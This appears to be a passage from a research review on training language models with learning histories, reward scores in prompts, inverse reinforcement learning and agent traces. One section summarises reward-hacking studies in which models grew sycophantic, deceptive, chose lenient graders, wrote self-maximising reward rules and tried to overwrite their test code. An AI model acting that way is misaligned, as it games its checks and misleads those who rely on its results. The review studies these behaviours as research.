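Sasnauskas and colleagues found something similar in a small Dark Room with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. The ordinary model's return fell from 306.8 to 143.5 when an attacker altered the rewards. A model trained under attack scored 267.5 against the same attacker and 267.4 with unaltered rewards, so it resisted the attack but did worse than the ordinary model when there was no attack.

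These models weren't trained on learning histories, so the results don't carry over directly to algorithm distillation. Lin and colleagues show that the target of algorithm distillation is the source algorithm, so in theory a perfect copy should be as easy to fool as the original. UCB, for example, does badly under attack and doesn't check for deception, so a model copied from it wouldn't be expected to check either.

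### Scores in a language model's prompt

Language models usually haven't trained on data as orderly as a grid-world history, but they may still be able to use scores. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's past attempts at a task into its prompt, each with a number labelled "Reward", and asked it to try again.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, a player can divide 8 by 8 to get 1, subtract that from 7 to get 6, and multiply by 4. After each step, a second copy of the model, GPT-4.1, rated from 0 to 3 how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. With 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and its earlier attempts in view, the model solved 90%. With 50 independent attempts, it solved 49%, even though the researchers used a perfect checker to pick out the successes. When asked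 to criticise and revise its work in words, it solved 47%.

GPT-4.1 produced these scores itself, so they contain no outside information. They record which attempts it rated as promising. The method also has another advantage over independent attempts, because a model given its past failures can avoid repeating them. To control for this, Song and colleagues ran a version that gave the model its past attempts without scores and required a different response each time. This version did significantly worse, and setting every score to zero also lowered performance.

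Even so, setting every score to zero doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. In the main version, the prompt alternated between instructions to try something new and instructions to build on the highest-scoring attempts. With every score at zero, the second instruction is useless, and the prompt falsely implies that every attempt failed. Shuffling the scores among the attempts would be a better control, because the instruction would still make sense but would point to the wrong attempts.

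In another test, the model wrote abstracts for scientific papers published after its training data ended. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the draft. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, but when the model saw its scores, it kept improving over 200 rounds. It couldn't have known the abstracts beforehand, so this is the paper's best evidence that a language model can extract information from a numerical score. However, the score favours longer drafts, and any part of the gain that came from length doesn't support that conclusion.

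Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it wrote stories. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that look up earlier text. Of the 2,048 heads, 597 attended significantly more or less to high-scoring attempts, while chance would produce about 100. The better stories had higher scores, so some of these heads may be responding to the quality of the writing instead of the score. Swapping the scores of a good and a bad story would show which of the two a head responds to.

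On competition mathematics, how much scores outperformed written criticism depended on the competition. On problems from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, the same Qwen model solved 33.3% with scores, compared with 16.7% and 23.3% with two forms of written criticism and about 9% on a single attempt. On the AIME, it solved 46.7% with scores and 43.3% with the better form of criticism, a gap of about one problem in 30. When Qwen was allowed to reason at length first, the better form of criticism matched scores on HMMT, at 60.0%, and solved one more problem than scores on the AIME, at 83.3% to 80.0%.

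### When a model learns only from successes

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a simpler task. The model reads a bank customer's question, assigns it one of 77 labels, and is told only whether the label was right. The feedback is in words, so the model doesn't have to interpret a number. With up to thousands of past questions to draw on, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy. When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, the models barely improved.

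But the 72.2% comes from a version in which a program discarded every wrong answer before building the prompt, so the model saw only correct examples. It had to produce those examples by guessing, which takes some exploration, but it could then learn from them as it would from a teacher's answers. Much of the sensitivity to reward was therefore in the program. When the prompt included all the past answers, right and wrong, the models didn't learn effectively.

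Part of the reason is that a wrong answer provides very little information. If all 77 labels are equally likely, learning that a guess was right identifies the label, which provides 6.3 bits. Learning that it was wrong leaves 76 labels and provides about 0.02 bits. This explains why mistakes don't help. They probably do harm because the model copies them, since a wrong label in the prompt is still an example of a question followed by a label. Gumaan likewise found that small models became more likely to repeat failed requests. When Monea and colleagues gave the model a different random selection of past answers each time, it could learn to some extent even with mistakes included.

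These results seem to conflict with those of Kwon, Koh and colleagues, who found that altering the scores of past attempts hardly affected language models. The difference may come from the tasks. A past attempt at a programming problem contains useful code, and a capable model can often identify its errors without a score. A bank question with a label attached contains no such clue, so the model has only the feedback. If so, scores matter most when the attempt alone doesn't show whether it worked, as in Dark Room.

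### What a learner's progress reveals about its goal

Many traces have no scores. The Pencil Code records, for example, show what students changed but not what they were trying to achieve. An observer has to infer their goals, which is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. The usual methods assume that the agent being observed is an expert. In 2019 Jacq and colleagues proposed Learning from a Learner, in which the observer watches an agent improve and infers what reward would explain the changes. Their method assumes that each policy is better than the last, which is rarely true of people.

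*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, by Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, instead assumes that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent on red squares and time spent on blue ones, with unknown weights $\omega$. Let $\theta_t$ be the adjustable numbers in the learner's policy at stage $t$, and let $\psi(\theta_t)$ be the expected total of each feature under that policy. The expected return is then $\omega \cdot \psi(\theta_t)$, and one learning step of size $\alpha_t$ changes the policy by

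$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \, \nabla_\theta \psi(\theta_t)\, \omega.$$

The observer can see the left-hand side. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \psi(\theta_t)$ describes how each adjustment would change the time spent on each colour, and the observer can estimate it from the learner's behaviour. Only $\omega$ is unknown, so the observer uses least squares to find the value that best fits all the steps.

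Suppose the policy has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first by one unit adds two steps on red, and raising the second by one unit adds one step on red and one on blue. With a step size of 0.1, the observer sees the first number rise by 0.2 and the second by 0.4. The first change gives $0.2 = 0.1 \times 2\omega_{\text{red}}$, so red has a weight of 1. The second gives $0.4 = 0.1 \times (\omega_{\text{red}} + \omega_{\text{blue}})$, so blue has a weight of 3. The learner therefore values blue squares three times as much as red ones, even if it still spends most of its time on red.

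The method fails in a few situations. If every adjustment that adds time on red adds the same amount on blue, the observer can recover only the sum of the two weights. If the step size is unknown, doubling it and halving the weights fits the changes equally well, so the observer can recover only the ratio between the weights. If the learner has stopped improving, the left-hand side is zero and a reward of zero everywhere fits perfectly, so the method can't recover the reward from an expert's record.

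In practice the observer sees only behaviour, so Ramponi and colleagues apply behavioural cloning to the episodes from each stage and treat the difference between successive clones as the learning step. This works only if the episodes stay grouped by stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also works from actions alone, but assumes that the observer knows the learner's step size.

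### When the goal stays hidden

A learner's actions may reveal very little about the rewards without some assumption about how it learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner that picks the same option every time. This is perfect play if that option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, but also if all the options are worth the same, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart however long the record is.

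The observer can do much better if the learner keeps choosing inferior options now and then, and chooses them less often the worse they are. A standard model of this, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an option proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the learner picks the better option. If a film fan ends up watching thrillers twice as often as comedies, the difference in reward is

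$$R_{\text{thriller}} - R_{\text{comedy}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.69}{\beta}.$$

Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the learner's choices, so the observer can recover only the differences between rewards, and only if $\beta$ is known. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of the observer's estimate shrinks over time as long as the learner's own estimates converge and the learner keeps trying every option often enough. Their method counts choices without using their order, so it infers rewards from the learner's lasting inconsistency rather than from its progress.

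*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo et al., 2021) studies how an observer can estimate the payouts of a bandit's arms by watching a learner that is still exploring, which it calls the inverse bandit problem. An observer who knows that the learner follows a rule like UCB can estimate how bad an arm is from how often the learner pulls it. UCB always pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more, so the arms' scores stay roughly equal over time. If the learner has pulled one arm 9,900 times and another 100 times, their bonuses are about 0.04 and 0.43, so the second arm's average payout must be about 0.39 lower. The observer would learn almost nothing about the second arm from a greedy learner that gave up on it after one pull. Guo and colleagues prove a general trade-off in which less exploration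 by the learner makes the observer's estimate less accurate.

Researchers designed all of these procedures to extract a learner's goal from its record. They show that the record can contain the goal, but not that a model trained to imitate the record will extract it. Algorithm distillation usually does little to train a model to infer the goal, because the rewards are in the context. However, Laskin and colleagues used random masking in training, which sometimes hid rewards from the model. The model then had to make some inference from the learner's movements to predict its next action. Researchers could test whether the model learned to do this by giving it a Dark Room record with every reward hidden and checking whether it heads for the square that the learner was returning to more and more often.

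### Pursuing the score itself

None of this trains a model to pursue high scores for their own sake. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the learner correctly, and sometimes the correct prediction is a low score. For example, training made the student simulators of Koutcheme and colleagues solve tasks later. If training on learners' traces automatically produced a drive for high grades, these models should have solved them sooner.

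In most of the experiments, pursuing the score and doing the task are the same thing. An experiment can separate them only if the score is wrong, as in Sasnauskas and colleagues' slot machine experiment. There, the model trained under attack gave up high displayed payouts to get better true ones, treating the displayed payout as evidence of the true one. The ordinary model followed the false payouts, but it had no way of knowing they were false, so its failure doesn't show that it preferred them.

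Song and colleagues' story-writing test is a weaker check. A model that learned to score well with the judge that rated its drafts might score badly with another judge. In a separate evaluation, the stories in this test beat those produced using written self-criticism in 86% of comparisons, and beat the best of 50 independent attempts in 94%. But both judges were language models and may have had the same weaknesses.

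Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the grading without doing the task properly. The evidence for a disposition to do this comes from language models trained on text about reward hacking. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, January 2025), Hu and colleagues continued pretraining models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set discussed the idea that Anthropic's model Claude often hacks rewards, and the other the idea that it doesn't. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Models trained on the first set became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the code that tested their answers. Models trained on the second set did these things as often as before or less often. Ordinary safety and helpfulness training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour,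 though slight differences sometimes remained.

For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues collected about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a weak grading method on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short function, and fine-tuned several models on them. The trained models also exploited other kinds of grading methods. They tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when given the choice, and when asked to write the rule for their own reward, they tended to write one that gave them the maximum. GPT-4.1 also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to grading. It is uncertain how large the effect would be in practice, because the examples were much simpler than real training tasks and the models learned the exploits from written examples instead of discovering them through reinforcement learning.

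In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues tested whether removing bad outcomes from the training data is enough to prevent reward hacking. They told a model to exploit faulty tests in programming tasks, kept only the answers in which it hadn't done so, and trained the model on those answers without the original instruction. Even so, the trained model hacked more often than before, probably because some of the reasoning in the training data still focused on the tests and how to pass them, even where the final answer was sound. When traces include the steps as well as the result, filtering by outcome alone can leave in the habits of thought that lead to bad outcomes.

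These three studies are about language models, and none used learning histories. They also do not establish whether the models pursue the score or have only learned to behave like a model that games its grader. Researchers could use the tampering test here too, by showing a model from *School of Reward Hacks* several past attempts in which the exploit earned a low score and honest work earned a high one. A model that pursues the score should switch to honest work, while one that games its grader out of habit should keep using the exploit. The second model would be insensitive to reward in the ordinary sense, even though it games its grader.

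Conversely, a copy of a Dark Room learner can respond to every reward it sees and still have no tendency to tamper with the scoring, because no learner in its data ever had the chance. To find out whether it would tamper, researchers would have to add a square that raises the displayed reward without counting towards the task. But a source algorithm that receives only the displayed reward would also go to that square, so a copy that went there might just be imitating that algorithm faithfully. The test is informative only if the context also shows which rewards count and some learners in the training data used that information.

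## How much of this is already in ordinary pretraining data?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from web pages, books and code. Most of this text is finished work, such as published proofs without the author's failed attempts and code without its earlier versions. But a corpus of trillions of words could still contain many mistakes followed by corrections. If it does, later training on learners' traces may only bring out habits the model already has.

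### Where the unfinished work is

Software is probably the richest source. Programmers save their changes as commits and propose groups of commits to a project as pull requests, often with a discussion attached. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models on such records, reports about 300 million pull requests in public repositories.

A commit still shows much less than a Pencil Code trace, because a programmer may run a program 20 times before committing. It shows what changed, but not which files the programmer read first or which test failed. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) collected 377,618 histories of how code files changed, with a median of only three commits each. Pretraining corpora usually leave out even these short histories, because they present code as separate files.

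Forum threads come closer to retry data. A thread on the programming site Stack Overflow may start with a broken program and its error message and end with a fix that worked. But one person makes the mistake and another corrects it, which might be one reason models correct other people's errors more readily than their own. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, including errors that editors later removed, but corpora normally take only the current version. Some worked solutions in mathematics include a check or a false start.

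Few studies have measured how common any of this is. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and found that backtracking and checking were infrequent even there. A large enough corpus could still contain many examples. If one document in a thousand contained a correction, a billion documents would contain a million corrections.

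A model may also learn to use its context without seeing anyone improve. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that transformers learned from examples in their context only when items in the training data appeared in clusters and many kinds of item were rare. The effect was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one context to another. Ordinary language has all three properties. For example, an unusual name may appear many times in one story and never again, while a common name like "Anna" refers to different people in different stories. But learning from supplied examples doesn't require a model to try something, fail and try again.

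### Four habits and two models

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to explain why the same reinforcement learning procedure improved one small model much more than another. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown for 250 steps, and both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

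They looked for the cause in four behaviours, which one of their Countdown problems can illustrate. The player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

- Verification means checking a result, such as noticing that 30 + 3 = 33 is one too many.
- Backtracking means dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate target, such as making 8 first.
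- Backward chaining means working from the answer, for example by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and looking for an 8.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama, and more often even than a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which rarely backtracked. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces in some successful attempts.

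To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions and was told which behaviours to use. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. One control removed the reasoning from the solutions, and another replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Llama scored about 30% to 35% with either, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement.

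Fine-tuning on solutions that used the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked just as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Li and colleagues similarly found that wrong final answers in reasoning traces did little harm. The wrong solutions only had to give the model useful behaviours to try, because the reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded correct answers. The result therefore doesn't show that correct answers are unnecessary.

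When the fine-tuning data contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made the model backtrack and verify more, but use subgoals and backward chaining less. Which habits are useful probably depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used the same framework to study other models, but replaced backward chaining, which wasn't relevant to its task, with enumeration (going through the possible cases).

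In the last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues changed the pretraining data. They sorted mathematical web pages into a set that showed the four behaviours and a set that showed little of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, giving 8.3 million tokens of each. Llama continued pretraining on one set or the other and then went through the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. It performed about as well as Qwen when pretrained on the set with the behaviours, but improved only a little when pretrained on the other.

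This is good evidence that the behaviours in a model's training text affect what it can learn later. It is weaker evidence about the web, because the larger Qwen model was explicitly told to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first set, but not when it rewrote the second. Llama may have learned as much from Qwen's additions as from the original web text. The text also amounts to only about two millionths of the 4 trillion tokens that some models of this size train on, but Llama trained on it in concentrated form, just before reinforcement learning. The same text scattered through a whole corpus might have had much less effect.

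### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in training its model R1-Zero, when the ability to reconsider earlier steps seemed to emerge during reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. This base model already wrote phrases like "wait" and "Aha!" and sometimes restarted a solution. Reinforcement learning made this behavior more frequent but didn't create it.

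The most common phrases also differed between model families. Qwen models tended to write "double-check" or "check again", and Llama models "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that this comes from differences in pretraining data, which seems likely, since these models hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection might still help, since a model may reflect mostly when its attempt is already going badly, which would lower the accuracy of the reflective answers.

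They also found a reason to doubt that longer answers are a sign of reflection. Some common training programs divide the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per word than a short one. Gandhi and colleagues used a program with this flaw, so their accuracy results are better evidence than the growing length of Qwen's answers.

A behaviour that appears before reinforcement learning may still not come from ordinary web text. The Qwen math models answered questions best with no special prompt format, and their developers had included question-and-answer data in pretraining. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that these "base" models had effectively received some fine-tuning already.

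*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) avoided much of this problem by using OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish saved versions from throughout pretraining. It tested 40 of these versions on six sets of problems. The main test gave the model a solution containing a deliberate error, followed by the word "Wait," and had the model continue from there. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on only 198 billion tokens wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

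In 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. This is weak evidence of reflection, since some sets had more than 8,000 problems and any correct answer counted, even if the model just ignored the faulty solution. More convincingly, accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computation used averaged 0.76.

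The researchers also measured how much the word "Wait" contributed. On one set of problems, accuracy followed

$$A_{\text{wait}} = e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{silent}},$$

where $e$ is how often the model openly questions the solution after "Wait", $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt says "Wait, I made a mistake", and $A_{\text{silent}}$ is its accuracy when it gets no such prompt and doesn't comment on the error. If a model questions the solution 40% of the time, and the two accuracies are 50% and 10%, it scores 26%. More pretraining raised $e$, so the models became more likely to treat "Wait" as a sign that something was wrong.

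The models found it harder to correct their own mistakes. On problems that every version of a given size had got wrong, they corrected at least one answer in 154 of the 240 combinations. They questioned their answers more often as pretraining went on, but their accuracy rose much less consistently. Ye and colleagues had found that models trained on clean arithmetic showed the same gap between noticing an error and repairing it.

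The researchers were surprised to see this much reflection in models trained on ordinary web data. They didn't identify which documents caused it. The source could be forum threads, dialogue in novels, or many slight examples that nobody would call corrections.

### Adding traces between pretraining and fine-tuning

Many AI developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which a pretrained model trains on billions of tokens of more specialised text before its final fine-tuning. For programming agents, this text often includes pull requests and records of other agents at work. Recorded sessions of human programmers would show more of the search for a solution, but expert sessions are expensive to collect.

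*daVinci-Dev* trained models on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests and 74,000 agent runs, three quarters of which ended with failing tests. The table shows how many problems two Qwen models then solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All the models had the same final fine-tuning on successful runs.

| Mid-training data | 32 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
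| None | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| Python pull requests and agent runs | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| All pull requests | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| All pull requests and agent runs | 56.1% | 58.5% |

The 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests made no difference by themselves. The full collection helped a little, and the agent runs added 0.3 to 2.0 points. Pull requests helped much more when the final fine-tuning used a smaller public dataset, raising the larger model from 38.0% to 46.4%. A strong final fine-tuning stage seems to teach much of the same material as the pull requests.

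The way *daVinci-Dev* prepared the pull requests may also have limited what they could teach. Each record showed the model the files that the programmer eventually changed, labelled as the relevant files found. *daVinci-Dev* identified these files from the finished change, so the record contains no search and no wrong files, and resembles the work of an expert who already knew which files to change. A language model also rewrote many of the commit messages, so even the human part of the data was partly synthetic.

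Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a more direct comparison. They mid-trained a model with 30 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with or without agent traces, and then gave both versions the same fine-tuning. The model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified with no mid-training, 60.5% after mid-training without agent traces and 63.5% after mid-training with them. The difference was larger when they averaged over six harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), where the scores were 48.1%, 49.9% and 59.8% in the same order. Each comparison is based on a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

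It is less clear what the model learned from the traces. They include recoveries from failure, but they also show how to call tools and read the replies, and the final fine-tuning probably gave the model less exposure to most of the harnesses. Removing only the recoveries would separate their effect from that of the tool-use examples, but Singhal and colleagues removed the traces as a whole.

Models learned something narrower from commit histories. When code changes made up half of a short mid-training run, the model could work out a file's final contents from its history in 29.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for a model trained without them. This requires tracking many edits, but not knowing why the programmer made them. Scores on this test also poorly predicted how well a model worked as an agent after fine-tuning.

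Training the model to predict the tools' replies as well as the agent's actions lowered its score from 37.8% to 27.5%. But predicting outcomes had helped the agents in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. The replies in this experiment were often long file listings and test logs, and Singhal and colleagues think predicting them took capacity away from learning what to do.

### Should the failures stay in?

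Developers often keep only the runs that succeed. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use a command line, warns that this can remove the failed installations and dead ends that a model would learn to recover from. *AREX-2* (2026) keeps only runs that end well, but it leaves their failed attempts in the training data and masks the steps that made no progress.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested them on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The 32-billion-weight model solved 20.6% of the tasks after training on 8,100 successful runs. It solved 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed runs, so it can learn a good deal from failed runs. But it solved 19.1% with only 1,700 successful runs that contained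 no error messages. The 8-billion-weight model solved just 3.5% with the failed runs and 7.9% with the error-free successes. The three sets of runs cover different tasks, so the failed runs may look less useful partly because they came from harder tasks.

Another of their tests used the same tasks throughout and trained on either the longest or the shortest of several successful runs at each task. The longest runs had more steps with errors (3.8 on average, compared with 2.7), but the larger student did slightly worse when trained on them (12.7%, compared with 13.9%). So more mistakes don't automatically make better training data. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found a benefit from recoveries, but it used verified repairs and tested the model on tasks that already contained an error.

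*ICPRL* (2026) comes closer to comparing learning histories with expert demonstrations. It fine-tuned some models for interactive physics tasks on examples that often included five to ten attempts before a success, and others on the same number of examples that succeeded on the first attempt. Models trained on first-attempt successes started strongly, but those trained on several attempts kept improving as their history grew. Laskin and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because language models produced the multi-attempt examples and a systematic search produced the others.

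Failures alone are not enough, though. *WebSynthesis* (2025) trained web-browsing agents on different parts of a search. Agents trained only on examples of turning back succeeded 1.49% of the time and tended to press the back button too early. Agents trained only on progress towards the goal succeeded 5.97% of the time. The full method, which combined the two, reached 14.93%, but it also added a stage of training on how to read web pages, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the combination.

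Sorting runs by their final result can also go wrong because the result is unreliable. *Terminal-World* (2026) had four language models review 300 runs that had failed an automatic check, and the majority verdict was that about two thirds had completed the task. The reviewers may have been too generous, but some "failed" runs are probably good demonstrations. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), selecting runs by how the agent worked gave a higher overall score than selecting them by outcome (30.66 compared with 26.13), although selecting by outcome improved results in slightly more of the 12 test settings.

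### When another model wrote the trace

Most of these traces come from other language models, and the best-performing model isn't always the best one to copy. Yang and colleagues took 8,100 tasks that four models had all solved and trained students on each model's runs.

| Model that produced the runs | Its own score | Turns per run | 8-billion-weight student | 32-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
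| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the strongest model, but its students were the weakest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often each model inspected a relevant file or folder before acting, which DeepSeek did for 13.4% of its actions and Claude for only 2.5%. When they stopped the larger student from learning some of DeepSeek's relevant inspections, its score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they left out the same number of turns at random.

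The argument about the prize and the frog suggests why this might happen. A strong model can often guess what a file contains and act without opening it. A student that copies the action without the knowledge behind it will also guess, but less accurately. DeepSeek's inspections put the information into the trace, where the student can use it. The other two models fit this explanation, since GLM-5 inspected before acting slightly more often than Qwen3.5-Plus (7.3% compared with 6.5%) and produced a better large student. But four models are too few to establish a general rule.

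These models had fixed weights while they produced their runs, so a run can show a model correcting a mistake within a task, but successive runs won't show it getting better from one task to the next. The runs are closer to expert demonstrations with some mistakes in them than to learning histories. A model's habit of correcting itself comes from its own earlier training, and training another model on its runs passes that habit on without revealing whether it began with human text, reinforcement learning or an even earlier model.

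### What researchers have not removed

Few studies have removed improvement traces from a corpus and retrained a model without them. Singhal and colleagues did so for agent traces, but only in mid-training, after the model had finished pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues compared training on text with and without the four behaviours, but their model had already been trained on a large part of the web. Neither experiment shows what a model would be like if its training data contained no examples of anyone correcting a mistake.

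*Where RL Breaks* (2026) describes another way to link a behaviour to its source. The method finds phrases that tend to appear when a model fails during reinforcement learning, then retrieves pretraining documents that contain them. It continues pretraining on those documents and repeats the reinforcement learning. A control run uses documents retrieved with neutral phrases. This can test whether more of a certain kind of text helps, but not whether the model needed that text.

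Corrections are hard to remove from pretraining data because they have no reliable marker. A filter that deleted every page containing "wait" would remove many unrelated pages and miss a forum post in which someone replaces a line of code without comment. Deleting whole forums would catch more corrections, but it would also remove much of the text that teaches the model programming. If a model trained on the remaining data corrected fewer errors, the reason might be that it knows less about programming and so recognises fewer of them.
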